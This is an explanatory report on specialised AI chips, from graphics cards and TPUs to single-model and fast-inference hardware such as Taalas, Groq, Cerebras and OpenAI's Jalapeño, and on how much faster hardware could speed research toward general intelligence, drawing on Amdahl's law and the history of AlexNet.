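# Specialised AI hardware and progress toward general intelligence

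## What specialised AI chips do, and how they could speed up research

Specialised AI hardware consists of chips designed or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI. It ranges from graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing video games, to chips that can run only one model. Such hardware makes AI models faster and cheaper to build and use. It is less clear how much it speeds up the research that AI companies hope will lead to general intelligence. Research also involves having ideas, writing code and interpreting results, and more computing may not provide some of the abilities that present models lack.

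General intelligence here means the ability to do, and to learn to do, most of the cognitive work that people do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. That standard comes from an earlier scheme with five levels of AGI, so other writers can use the same term for something much stronger. The report also refers to the Legg-Hutter score, a more abstract measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Intelligence on that scale is a continuum with no sharp threshold for AGI.

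The choice matters because today's models outdo most people at many tasks and lag behind on others. The definition above includes learning because a model could pass a long list of tests with what it learned before release and still be unable to pick up a new job over several months.

### Training and inference

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with rules for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. The computer feeds text into the model, compares the model's prediction of the next token (often part of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

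A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) apply this rule to Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, and get roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, can do about 990 trillion operations a second at its rated peak. At that rate, one H100 would need about 23 years to train the model, so laboratories train on thousands of chips at once.

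Inference means running the trained model with its weights fixed. The chip first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. This second phase is usually the slow one, mainly because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory repeatedly.

Latency is how long one user waits, both for the first token and between later ones. Throughput is how many tokens a system produces per second across all users. An operator can raise throughput by processing many requests as a batch, but this often makes each user wait longer. A programmer using a coding assistant notices latency, while a laboratory testing a model on ten thousand questions overnight cares mostly about throughput. Patel and Singh add energy and cost per token as targets, and conclude that it makes little sense to ask for the single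 best chip because these targets generally trade off against each other.

### From general processors to single-model chips

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, can run any program, but neural networks need little of that flexibility. They mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, repeating this an enormous number of times in a predictable order. Ahsan, Dhungel and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Accelerators for Artificial Intelligence*, say CPUs are slow at this work because they have limited parallelism, low memory bandwidth and control circuitry that such repetitive tasks leave underused. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that do the multiplications at the same time.

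*Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026) compares the speed of the same 9-billion-parameter model on a desktop Intel CPU and on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, using a task in planning a wireless network. The average response time was 38.2 seconds on the CPU and 1.8 seconds on the graphics card, about 21 times faster, with no loss in the quality of the plans after an automatic checker had repaired them. This is one task on one desktop machine, but it gives a sense of the speedup from the first step away from general-purpose hardware.

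GPUs have become more specialised. Nvidia added units that only multiply matrices (grids of numbers), and the peak rate in a common 16-bit format rose from 312 trillion operations a second in the A100 of 2020 to about 2,250 trillion in the later B200, which uses two and a half times the power. A GPU still runs almost any new neural-network design, provided the software exists, but its speed depends heavily on the quality of that software. In independent tests that Patel and Singh cite, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations a second against an advertised 1,307 trillion, and was slower in practice than the nominally weaker H100, because AMD's software was less mature.

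Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip with a fixed purpose. Its core is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. This design makes it fast and energy-efficient at large matrix multiplications, but poor at running arbitrary programs. *The Role of Advanced Computer Architectures in Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Workloads* (2025) rates the flexibility of such chips as very low and says that a new ASIC can take several years to design and build. That rating looks too harsh for the TPU, which Google has used for quite different networks, including those for translation, the Go program AlphaGo and the training of its Gemini models. The rating is fair when a new method needs something other than large, regular matrix multiplications.

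Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are a compromise between flexible and specialised chips. Engineers can reconfigure the circuit after manufacture, which is useful while model designs keep changing, but programming an FPGA is laborious. ASICs are more specialised. *Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration* (2025) points out that designers often tie efficient ASICs to particular algorithms or number formats, which limits what else the chips can do.

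Specialisation can also limit how much data a chip can hold. Groq's language processing unit keeps all its data in about 230 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, so serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes around 576 chips in nine racks. Each user gets about 300 tokens a second, roughly ten times the rate of an H100, so a 1,000-token answer takes a little over three seconds instead of about half a minute.

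The extreme case is the HC1 from the Canadian start-up Taalas, whose engineers built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuit. In the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports that Taalas measured 17,000 tokens a second per user, nearly ten times faster than the best rival at the time. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.06 seconds. The main drawback is that the chip runs no other model, as CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) notes. Users can change how much text the model takes in and add small sets of extra weights to adjust its behaviour, but a different model requires a new chip, which Taalas says it can produce in two months. Bajic concedes that the model is not near the leading edge, and that storing most weights in very few bits made its answers somewhat worse than those of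 the same model on a GPU.

AMD has since bought Taalas, for up to $2.9 billion. According to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, AMD plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs, not in place of them. That seems sensible, because a single-model chip can serve a popular model very quickly, but nobody can train a new model on it.

### The experimental feedback loop

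In most AI research, the researcher tests an idea, looks at the result and picks the next idea to test. The researcher may be a person or, increasingly, an AI agent, which is a model that software allows to act over many steps. Whether a faster chip helps depends on the step and on who or what does it.

| Step | What happens | What a faster chip shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The researcher picks a change to test, such as a new rule for updating weights | The thinking, if an AI system does it |
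| Code | The researcher writes the program and removes its errors | The writing, if an AI system does it |
| Run | A group of chips trains a model with the change and another without it | The training, if the chip can train |
| Result | The researcher tests both models and compares them | The tests, which are inference, and the analysis, if an AI system does it |
| Next choice | The researcher keeps, drops or alters the idea | The thinking, if an AI system does it |

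A fast inference chip does little for a laboratory where people do all the thinking and coding, but it helps more as AI agents take over that work. While an experiment is running, the chip helps only if a model has to generate text as part of the experiment, as in reinforcement learning.

The distinction between latency and throughput also applies to the loop. A laboratory that doubles its number of chips can run twice as many experiments at once. But an experiment whose design depends on an earlier result still has to wait for that result, and only a shorter loop reduces the wait. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about fully automated research, where digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the outcomes. The wait is longest when an experiment involves the physical world, as in manufacturing better chips.

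### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering, which Gene Amdahl's work of 1967 made standard, gives the size of this limit. Let a job take one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time that somebody makes s times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part now takes p/s. The whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

How much a faster chip speeds up research depends on how much of the total time goes to the work it accelerates. Suppose an agent writes code for 20 hours and then starts a training run of 100 hours. An inference chip that makes the writing 15 times faster cuts it to 1 hour and 20 minutes, but the total only falls from 120 hours to about 101, a speedup of 1.18 times. Even instant writing would give a speedup of only 1.2 times, because the 100 hours of training remain. Training chips that are twice as fast would cut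 the total to 70 hours, a speedup of 1.71 times. If the agent instead spent 100 hours writing and 20 hours training, the same inference chip would make the whole process 4.5 times faster.

The formula assumes that the steps run one after another and that the amount of work in each stays the same, but neither has to be true. An agent can write the next experiment while the current one runs. If the two overlap completely, the loop takes 100 hours, and an inference chip that speeds up the writing can't shorten it further.

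The other assumption could be wrong in a way that favours fast inference. An agent with fast inference might keep its 20 hours and do 15 times as much analysis in them, catching errors and weak ideas before they reach the training cluster. If the extra analysis let it learn the same thing from a training run half as long, the loop would take 70 hours, the same as if training speed had doubled. Genewein and colleagues list better hypotheses and fewer necessary experiments among the ways capable AI systems could offset the rising difficulty of research. Whether thinking can replace computing to that degree is an empirical question. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other as the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

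### How fast the inputs have grown

Better chips are only one of the things that have driven AI forward. Genewein and colleagues separate three yearly growth factors:

- Compute per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year, over six decades.
- Investment in computing hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year, over the last decade.
- Algorithmic efficiency has grown by about 3 times a year, also over roughly a decade. This means that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls to a third each year.

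The product of these factors is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", the amount of old-style computing needed to match today's chips and methods together. Each factor is quite uncertain, though perhaps compute per dollar is the least so, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty, so the true rate could be significantly higher or lower. The report cites one estimate that puts recent algorithmic gains at about 6 times a year, and using that figure would double the product.

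The differences between the factors compound. Over ten years, growth of 1.5 times a year multiplies to about 58, 2.5 times to about 9,500, and 3 times to about 59,000. On these figures, cheaper computing has contributed much less than spending and better methods. The rate of 1.5 describes the long-term improvement of computer hardware in general, which began before AI chips existed, and does not reflect a jump such as the one Taalas claims for a single model.

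These factors are connected, however. Cheaper computing makes investment more attractive. Algorithmic progress has come largely from many small improvements, which researchers find by running experiments on chips. Some unknown part of the factor of 3 is therefore due to the other two factors.

### Direct and indirect effects of compute

If current models lack an ability that general intelligence requires, more compute might help in two ways. Developers could scale up the current training method, using a bigger model, more data and longer training, and the ability might appear. Researchers could also test more ideas each month, which might lead them sooner to a new method that produces the ability. That method might need no more compute than the current one.

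The case for a direct effect rests on scaling laws, the finding that model performance often improves predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. However, Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current approach will not reach human-level AGI by itself, even with the fine-tuning, long reasoning and tool use that developers now add to basic training. The missing parts they name include learning after deployment and making robust decisions in interactive settings. Brute force has also worked poorly in the past. Chess programs became strong by getting better at judging which moves to examine, and exhaustive search would have required an impractical amount of computation long before they reached their present level.

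The report illustrates this doubt with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. According to the report, such a model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

If this is right, applying the same method to more text of the same kind would not produce the new physics. But a laboratory able to test ten times as many training methods might still find one that lets a system form new concepts from raw observations. People arguing over whether "scaling is enough" often overlook that an argument against the direct effect does not refute the indirect one.

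The indirect effect needs separate evidence and faces different obstacles. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. By one estimate in the report, keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues argue that if AI systems could do the researchers' work, a laboratory could start 20 times as many of them within hours or weeks by giving them more chips. But they limit this argument to the cognitive side of research, and the experiments still have to run. Researchers also need a test of whether a new method has produced the missing ability, and no agreed test exists for general intelligence. With a poor test, a faster search would mostly find methods that score well without necessarily producing that ability.

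Chips best suited to the present method do the most for the direct effect, but may do little to help researchers find a replacement for that method. Patel and Singh observe that some techniques with large theoretical savings, such as models in which most connections are inactive in an irregular pattern, run poorly even on GPUs because of the way they access memory. A promising idea of this kind can lose its first comparison because of the hardware rather than its merits. Researchers looking for a successor could still use a chip with one model built in to write code quickly, but they would have to test the successor on other hardware.

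## Graphics chips and the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012

Unsuitable hardware once held back neural networks. Backpropagation, which works out how to change each weight to reduce a network's error, dates from 1963 according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), and other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, date from 1982, and researchers were training them with backpropagation by 1989. Yet deep networks, which have many layers, won wide acceptance only after a contest in 2012. In the years just before the contest, a few groups had moved their training from CPUs to graphics cards.

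### Why matrix arithmetic suits a graphics card

Each unit in a network layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the weights form a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix W. If the columns of a second matrix X hold the inputs for a batch of 192 examples, the product WX contains every weighted sum for the batch. That product has 192,000 entries, each requiring 1,000 multiplications. No entry depends on any other, so a GPU can spread the work over hundreds of cores. Batching also lets the chip use each weight it fetches from memory for many examples.

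Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) measured how much a graphics chip sped up neural network training in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They trained deep belief networks, an older design that learns patterns from unlabelled data, on an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores. Training ran 12 to 72 times faster than on CPUs with well-optimised software. The largest network in that test had 45 million weights, compared with 1.6 to 3.8 million in the earlier networks they looked up. It took 29 minutes to train on a million examples, against more than a day on a dual-core CPU. Training time for a four-layer network of about 100 million weights fell from several weeks to around a day.

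They had to reorganise the algorithm to get this speedup. Moving numbers between the computer's main memory and the card could take longer than the arithmetic, so they kept all the weights on the card and sent training examples over in large chunks. A network built from many small matrices ran only about 10 times faster, because small matrices gave the card less to do in parallel.

Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, used graphics cards for supervised training, where each example comes with the right answer. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they trained plain networks of up to 12 million weights with ordinary backpropagation. Their best network misread 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, a record at the time. The graphics card ran the main training steps about 40 times faster than a CPU. In 2011 their GPU-trained convolutional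 networks set records on several datasets of small images and won a traffic-sign recognition contest, making fewer errors than the human volunteers.

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants in its yearly contest received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and were ranked by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses.

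*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The team's entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single one had an error of about 18%, which would still have won easily.

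The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580 gaming card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. They wrote that the main limits on the network's size were GPU memory and how long they were willing to spend on training, and they expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve their results.

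Raina and colleagues measured speedups of 12 to 72 times. Without a speedup of that size, a six-day run would take between 72 and 432 days. In a year, a researcher could do about 60 six-day runs one after another, but only five 72-day runs, and could not finish a single 432-day run. These figures are only illustrative, because Raina and colleagues used different networks and cards.

Many of AlexNet's improvements were too small to find without repeated training. Using two graphics cards cut top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a network on one card with half as many filters per convolutional layer. Rescaling the outputs of neighbouring filters reduced the error by another 1.2 points, and changing how the network summarised nearby outputs reduced it by 0.3. Researchers can test some changes like these on small images first, as the team did with one of them, but a gain of 0.3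 points hardly justifies a training run that takes months.

### How much credit the chip deserves

Several other things that AlexNet depended on had arrived at about the same time as usable graphics cards.

| Ingredient | When it arrived | Its part in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation and convolutional networks | 1960s to 1980s | The training method and the basic design |
| Convenient general programming of Nvidia GPUs | 2007 | Training in five to six days on two gaming cards |
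| The ImageNet contest | 2010 | About 1.2 million labelled training images |
| Rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for any negative input | 2010, in this kind of network | In a test on small images, training reached a set error rate six times sooner than with an older function |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | 2012 | Much less overfitting, meaning memorising the training images, but about twice as many training steps |

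The dataset alone can't explain the result, since the runner-up had the same images. Cireșan's networks are the best evidence for the chip's separate effect, because they set records with old learning methods before dropout existed, though on smaller problems. (Hooker lists the 2011 work among the jumps on ImageNet, but this seems to be a mistake, because the paper's tests used other image sets.) On ImageNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues found substantial overfitting without dropout, so a faster chip alone would not have given them the same margin.

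Giving each ingredient a percentage of the credit makes little sense because they depended on each other. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, which was manageable on a GPU. ReLU also made training faster, so part of the speedup came from mathematics rather than hardware.

*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) describes two ways to get more computing power, linking many machines together or using GPUs. Google had linked machines in 2012, when it used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A large company could therefore have trained something like AlexNet without GPUs, but a small university group probably couldn't have.

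If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, the long-run rate in the Google DeepMind report, that group would have had to wait about six years for CPUs to provide a 12-fold gain and about ten and a half years for a 72-fold gain. This is a crude estimate of how far graphics cards brought forward cheap training of this kind. It is probably too high for the field as a whole, since richer laboratories could have bought more CPUs in the meantime.

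Engineers had built special computers for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but Hooker explains that these efforts lacked shared software and a market large enough to pay for new versions. The GPU was a consumer product, and gamers paid for its development. AlexNet is therefore good evidence that cheap parallel computing sped up research, but weaker evidence that chips designed around one kind of model would do the same.

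### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued from cases like this in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use growing amounts of computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In his account, researchers build their own understanding into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler approach based on search or learning overtakes the system as computing gets cheaper. His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 ran on special hardware.

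AlexNet fits Sutton's argument against building detailed human knowledge into AI systems well, because its learned filters beat features that experts had designed. It still contained some human knowledge. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere in an image because its designers know that an object can appear anywhere. Sutton accepts broad assumptions of this kind.

The essay doesn't say which general method to scale, or when one will start to work. It also treats computing largely as a single quantity that gets cheaper, although the price of a calculation depends on whether the chip suits it.

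### The Hardware Lottery

Hooker's essay uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main historical example is the decades that deep networks spent on CPUs, whose low memory bandwidth slowed matrix multiplication. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages that most AI researchers used until the mid-1990s, also favoured a rival approach based on logical rules.

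The CPU example is less clear-cut than it looks, because Hooker says microprocessors improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, far more than the 12 to 72 times gained by moving to a GPU. A chip with the same relative advantage in 1989 would still have been much too slow for AlexNet, and ImageNet did not yet exist. Unsuitable hardware probably delayed the field by some years, but hardly by the whole three decades.

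Hooker argues that specialisation now makes unusual ideas more expensive to pursue. When she wrote, a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it pays off only if its use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for models that already sell. Her example of an idea that lost out is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are better at large matrix multiplications than at the routing steps it needed.

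That shows the hardware made researchers' work harder, but not that capsule networks would have won on better hardware. Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to test. She also doubts that the current approach is the only way forward, citing differences between brains and deep networks, such as brains' ability to keep old skills while learning new ones.

### The transformer and parallel chips

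*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 Google paper, introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The leading language networks before it were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one token at a time and updated an internal state at each step. Each step needed the result of the previous one, so a GPU could not process all the positions in a sentence at once.

A transformer compares every token with every other token directly. It turns the tokens into three matrices, Q (queries), K (keys) and V (values), and computes

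softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens, softmax turns each row of scores into proportions, and V supplies the content that the network mixes in those proportions. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication. In training, where the full text is already known, the chip can process all positions together. The comparisons take more arithmetic as texts get longer, since doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs, but GPUs do this arithmetic efficiently. The paper's smaller model trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs.

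The transformer suited the hardware because its designers had parallel training in mind. It also translated better than earlier systems, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from the chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that hardware built for transformers will lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds.

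### Etched and the case for programmable chips

In a June 2024 post, *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, the American start-up Etched described a planned inference chip called Sohu that could run only transformers. The company said the chips would be "useless" if another design replaced the transformer. Sohu was less specialised than chips from Taalas, which fixes one model's weights in silicon, because it was meant to run any transformer.

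Etched argued that flexibility wastes most of a GPU. By its count, the circuits that multiply matrices use about 2.7 billion of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or roughly 3%. Much of the rest is memory and wiring that any fast chip needs, so the possible gain is well below thirtyfold. The company claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s, or 20 per chip. Before the launch, the newsletter post *breaking down Etched's Sohu* noted that nobody had benchmarked the chip independently.

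The 2024 post cites the hardware lottery as a point in the company's favour. It says that once such chips are common, any replacement for the transformer will have to run faster on GPUs than transformers run on Sohu. If the twentyfold claim were right, a new design would need to be about 20 times more efficient than a transformer on the same GPU to match the cost of running a transformer on Sohu. Researchers call this kind of barrier architectural lock-in. It would mainly affect products at first, because laboratories would still train and compare new designs on other chips. But a laboratory has less reason to study a design that it could not afford to offer to customers.

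Etched has since moved away from the transformer-only position. When it announced a working chip and over $1 billion in customer contracts in June, Etched (2026) said its systems were also running Mamba and were meant for "models of all shapes". Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward. The 2024 post had listed state-space models among the designs that would make the chips useless. The announcement gives no speed figures and does not explain the change. On the same day, Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* still described a chip with the transformer's structure fixed in silicon.

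Investors don't seem worried. Etched raised another $700 million in August (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*). By then, its first chips were in use in a trading firm's data centre, according to Darth Sahara (2026, *Стартап Etched за 26 дней удвоил оценку до $21 млрд*).

People usually answer fears of lock-in by arguing that programmable chips keep the choice of model open. In Analytics India Magazine's *Etched Takes a Risky Bet on Transformers to Topple NVIDIA*, Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, contrasted his company's chips with accelerators from Nvidia or Google, which he said can run many kinds of model. Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms and software for promising hardware before it is widely available, which helps create a market for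 it. Mamba's developers instead designed their model to train efficiently on existing GPUs.

This reply counters the strongest form of lock-in, in which nobody can run a new design at all, but it is weaker against the difference in efficiency. The GPUs and TPUs that handled capsule networks so badly were programmable, and a new design that uses a GPU a tenth as efficiently turns a six-day experiment into a two-month one.

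## OpenAI's fast inference chips from Cerebras and Broadcom

In 2026 OpenAI began using chips from Cerebras, an American company whose processors are the size of a dinner plate, to make trained models generate text faster. OpenAI also designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, with the chipmaker Broadcom. Unlike the graphics cards of 2012, these chips don't speed up training, because OpenAI still trains its models on other hardware. They can therefore speed up research only where a model does some of the coding, testing or thinking.

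### Why memory limits how fast a model writes

To produce one token, a chip has to use every active weight in the model. In many large models only some weights are active at a time, because the model is a mixture of experts, a design that divides part of the network into blocks and uses a few of them for each token. On a GPU the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The processor has too little room to keep them, so it reads them again for every token. For one user, this sets a ceiling:

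tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

Jalapeño's memory delivers 15.4 terabytes a second. If a model has 50 gigabytes of active weights, one chip can generate at most 15,400 / 50 = 308 tokens a second. The chip also has to read the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text so far. In a long conversation with 10 gigabytes of cache, the maximum drops to about 257 tokens a second.

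The arithmetic could go much faster. At 4 bits per weight, 50 gigabytes hold 100 billion weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 200 billion operations. Jalapeño's rated peak of 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second would be enough for 67,000 tokens a second. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time.

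Batching uses the idle circuits, because one reading of the weights can serve many users. With 200 users, total output could reach about 60,000 tokens a second, but no single user would get more than 308. The gain is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, because different users need different blocks.

Several techniques can raise the ceiling for one user. Eight chips can each hold an eighth of the weights and read them at the same time, which raises the ceiling to about 2,460 tokens a second. Storing each weight in fewer bits also helps. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so reading the large model's weights once can yield several tokens. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained a version that yields up to eight tokens per pass when it presented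 Jalapeño at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors.

OpenAI also showed there that the formula leaves out the time data takes to travel between cores and chips. A rack of 128 Jalapeño chips has more than a petabyte a second of memory bandwidth, which by itself would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second per user without speculative decoding. The real system runs well below that rate because its arithmetic units also wait for data to arrive from other cores and chips.

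### Cerebras and OpenAI's fast modes

Cerebras avoids HBM by keeping the weights in SRAM, a faster kind of memory built into the processor. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, which is why the chip is so large. Each chip holds 44 gigabytes, according to the Cerebras post *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026). The 50-gigabyte model above would need two chips. A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits would need at least 12, each holding some of the layers and passing its results to the next.

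The first OpenAI model on this hardware was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) gives its speed as more than 1,000 tokens a second. Some of that speed comes from the model's size, since it is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex and has fewer weights to read. It also saves time by making small edits and not running tests unless the user asks.

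At that speed, delays outside the chip became noticeable. OpenAI changed its software and networking to cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80% and halve the wait for the first token. It planned to extend these changes to its other models.

In August OpenAI put a full-sized model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras chips. Its "Ultrafast" mode generates up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard rate, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026). Only selected customers had access at first.

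Whole tasks speed up by less than token generation does. Cerebras ran GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as writing reports, and Er reports that Ultrafast finished them 5.6 times sooner with no loss of quality. If token generation was 14 times faster in that test, Amdahl's law implies that generation had taken about 88% of the original time, with the rest going to other things, such as running tools and waiting for the network. In that case, the tasks would be less than nine times faster even if generation were instant.

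OpenAI may not need Cerebras for every fast mode. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, posted that Nvidia GPUs would run Ultrafast for the later GPT-6.1 Sol, according to a report carried by Formosa Deportiva (2026). Cerebras shares fell nearly 20% that week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Cerebras "a close partner" in reply, but the report does not quote him on which chips the new model uses or give a speed for the new mode. If SemiAnalysis is right, GPUs have at least become fast enough for OpenAI to sell a service under the same name.

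In December 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a system in which Nvidia GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras chips generate the answer, Investing News Network reports. Processing a prompt is limited mostly by arithmetic, which suits GPUs. The drawback is that the key-value cache has to cross the network from the GPUs to the Cerebras chips.

### Groq and Taalas

Nvidia now has its own SRAM chip, whose design it obtained in a $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025. Each chip has about 500 megabytes of memory, roughly double that of the earlier Groq chip. A rack called Groq 3 LPX contains 256 of the chips, giving it 128 gigabytes of memory and a combined bandwidth of 40 petabytes a second. At that bandwidth, the formula gives a ceiling of 800,000 tokens a second for the 50-gigabyte model.

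No measured speed comes close to that. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. That is about 290 microseconds per token, whereas reading the weights at the rack's full bandwidth would take less than one microsecond. A single user cannot draw on the full bandwidth because each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so the chips work partly in turn. The chips also spend time on arithmetic and on passing results to one another. With the weights stored on the chip, these delays set the speed.

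The next-fastest public service managed 870 tokens a second, but the comparison favoured Nvidia. Artificial Analysis tested the Groq rack through a private connection with one request at a time, while the public services were handling other customers. Gemma 4 31B is also small enough to fit in a single rack. Tom's Hardware estimates that a large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand Groq chips, because one of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs has about 576 times the memory of one Groq chip. To address this, NVIDIA (2026) describes a design in which Rubin GPUs handle the prompt and the attention steps, where the long text matters most, and Groq chips do much of the remaining work for each token.

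The Taalas HC1 has a model's weights built into its circuit, so it doesn't have to read them from memory. Financial Express (2026) gives measured speeds of 14,357 to 16,960 tokens a second, depending on conditions, slightly below the company's headline figure. Taalas expects to fit the chip to a new model in two months because it changes only two metal layers. The company planned a second generation for the largest models by the winter of 2026.

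The speeds below come from different models and tests, so they are only a rough guide.

| System | Where the weights are | Model | Tokens a second for one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | SRAM | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | OpenAI |
| Cerebras | SRAM | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 750 | OpenAI and Cerebras |
| Groq 3 LPX | SRAM | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
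| Taalas HC1 | Fixed in the circuit | Llama 3.1 8B | 14,357 to 16,960 | Taalas |
| Jalapeño | HBM | Kimi K2.5, a trillion weights | 694 | OpenAI |
| Jalapeño | HBM | GPT-OSS 120B | 1,459 | OpenAI |

The fastest chip runs the smallest model. A researcher who needs an agent to debug a training program may find a weaker model at 15,000 tokens a second less useful than a stronger one at 700.

### Jalapeño

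Jalapeño keeps the model's weights in HBM, and OpenAI tried to get closer to the memory's theoretical speed. Each group of cores has a fast connection to its own slice of memory, and a separate network carries the most frequent exchanges between cores. Unlike the Cerebras and Nvidia system, Jalapeño uses the same chips to process the prompt and generate the answer. OpenAI reasons that the balance between those two jobs keeps changing, so a fixed division would leave some chips idle.

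This seems to work well. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) mention a demonstration of Codex-Spark at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens a second. The same model runs only somewhat faster on Cerebras hardware.

OpenAI compared the Jalapeño chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three openly available models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt at peak throughput and completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. On DeepSeek R1, for example, a request took 1.65 seconds on Jalapeño and 5.99 seconds on the GB300.

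The same post reports that Jalapeño had 104 times more throughput than the GB300 at 169 tokens a second per user, the fastest the GB300 could go. At that speed the GB300 was serving very few users, while Jalapeño could still run large batches. The result matters to an operator who wants high speed for many users, but it doesn't mean that Jalapeño does 104 times as much work in general.

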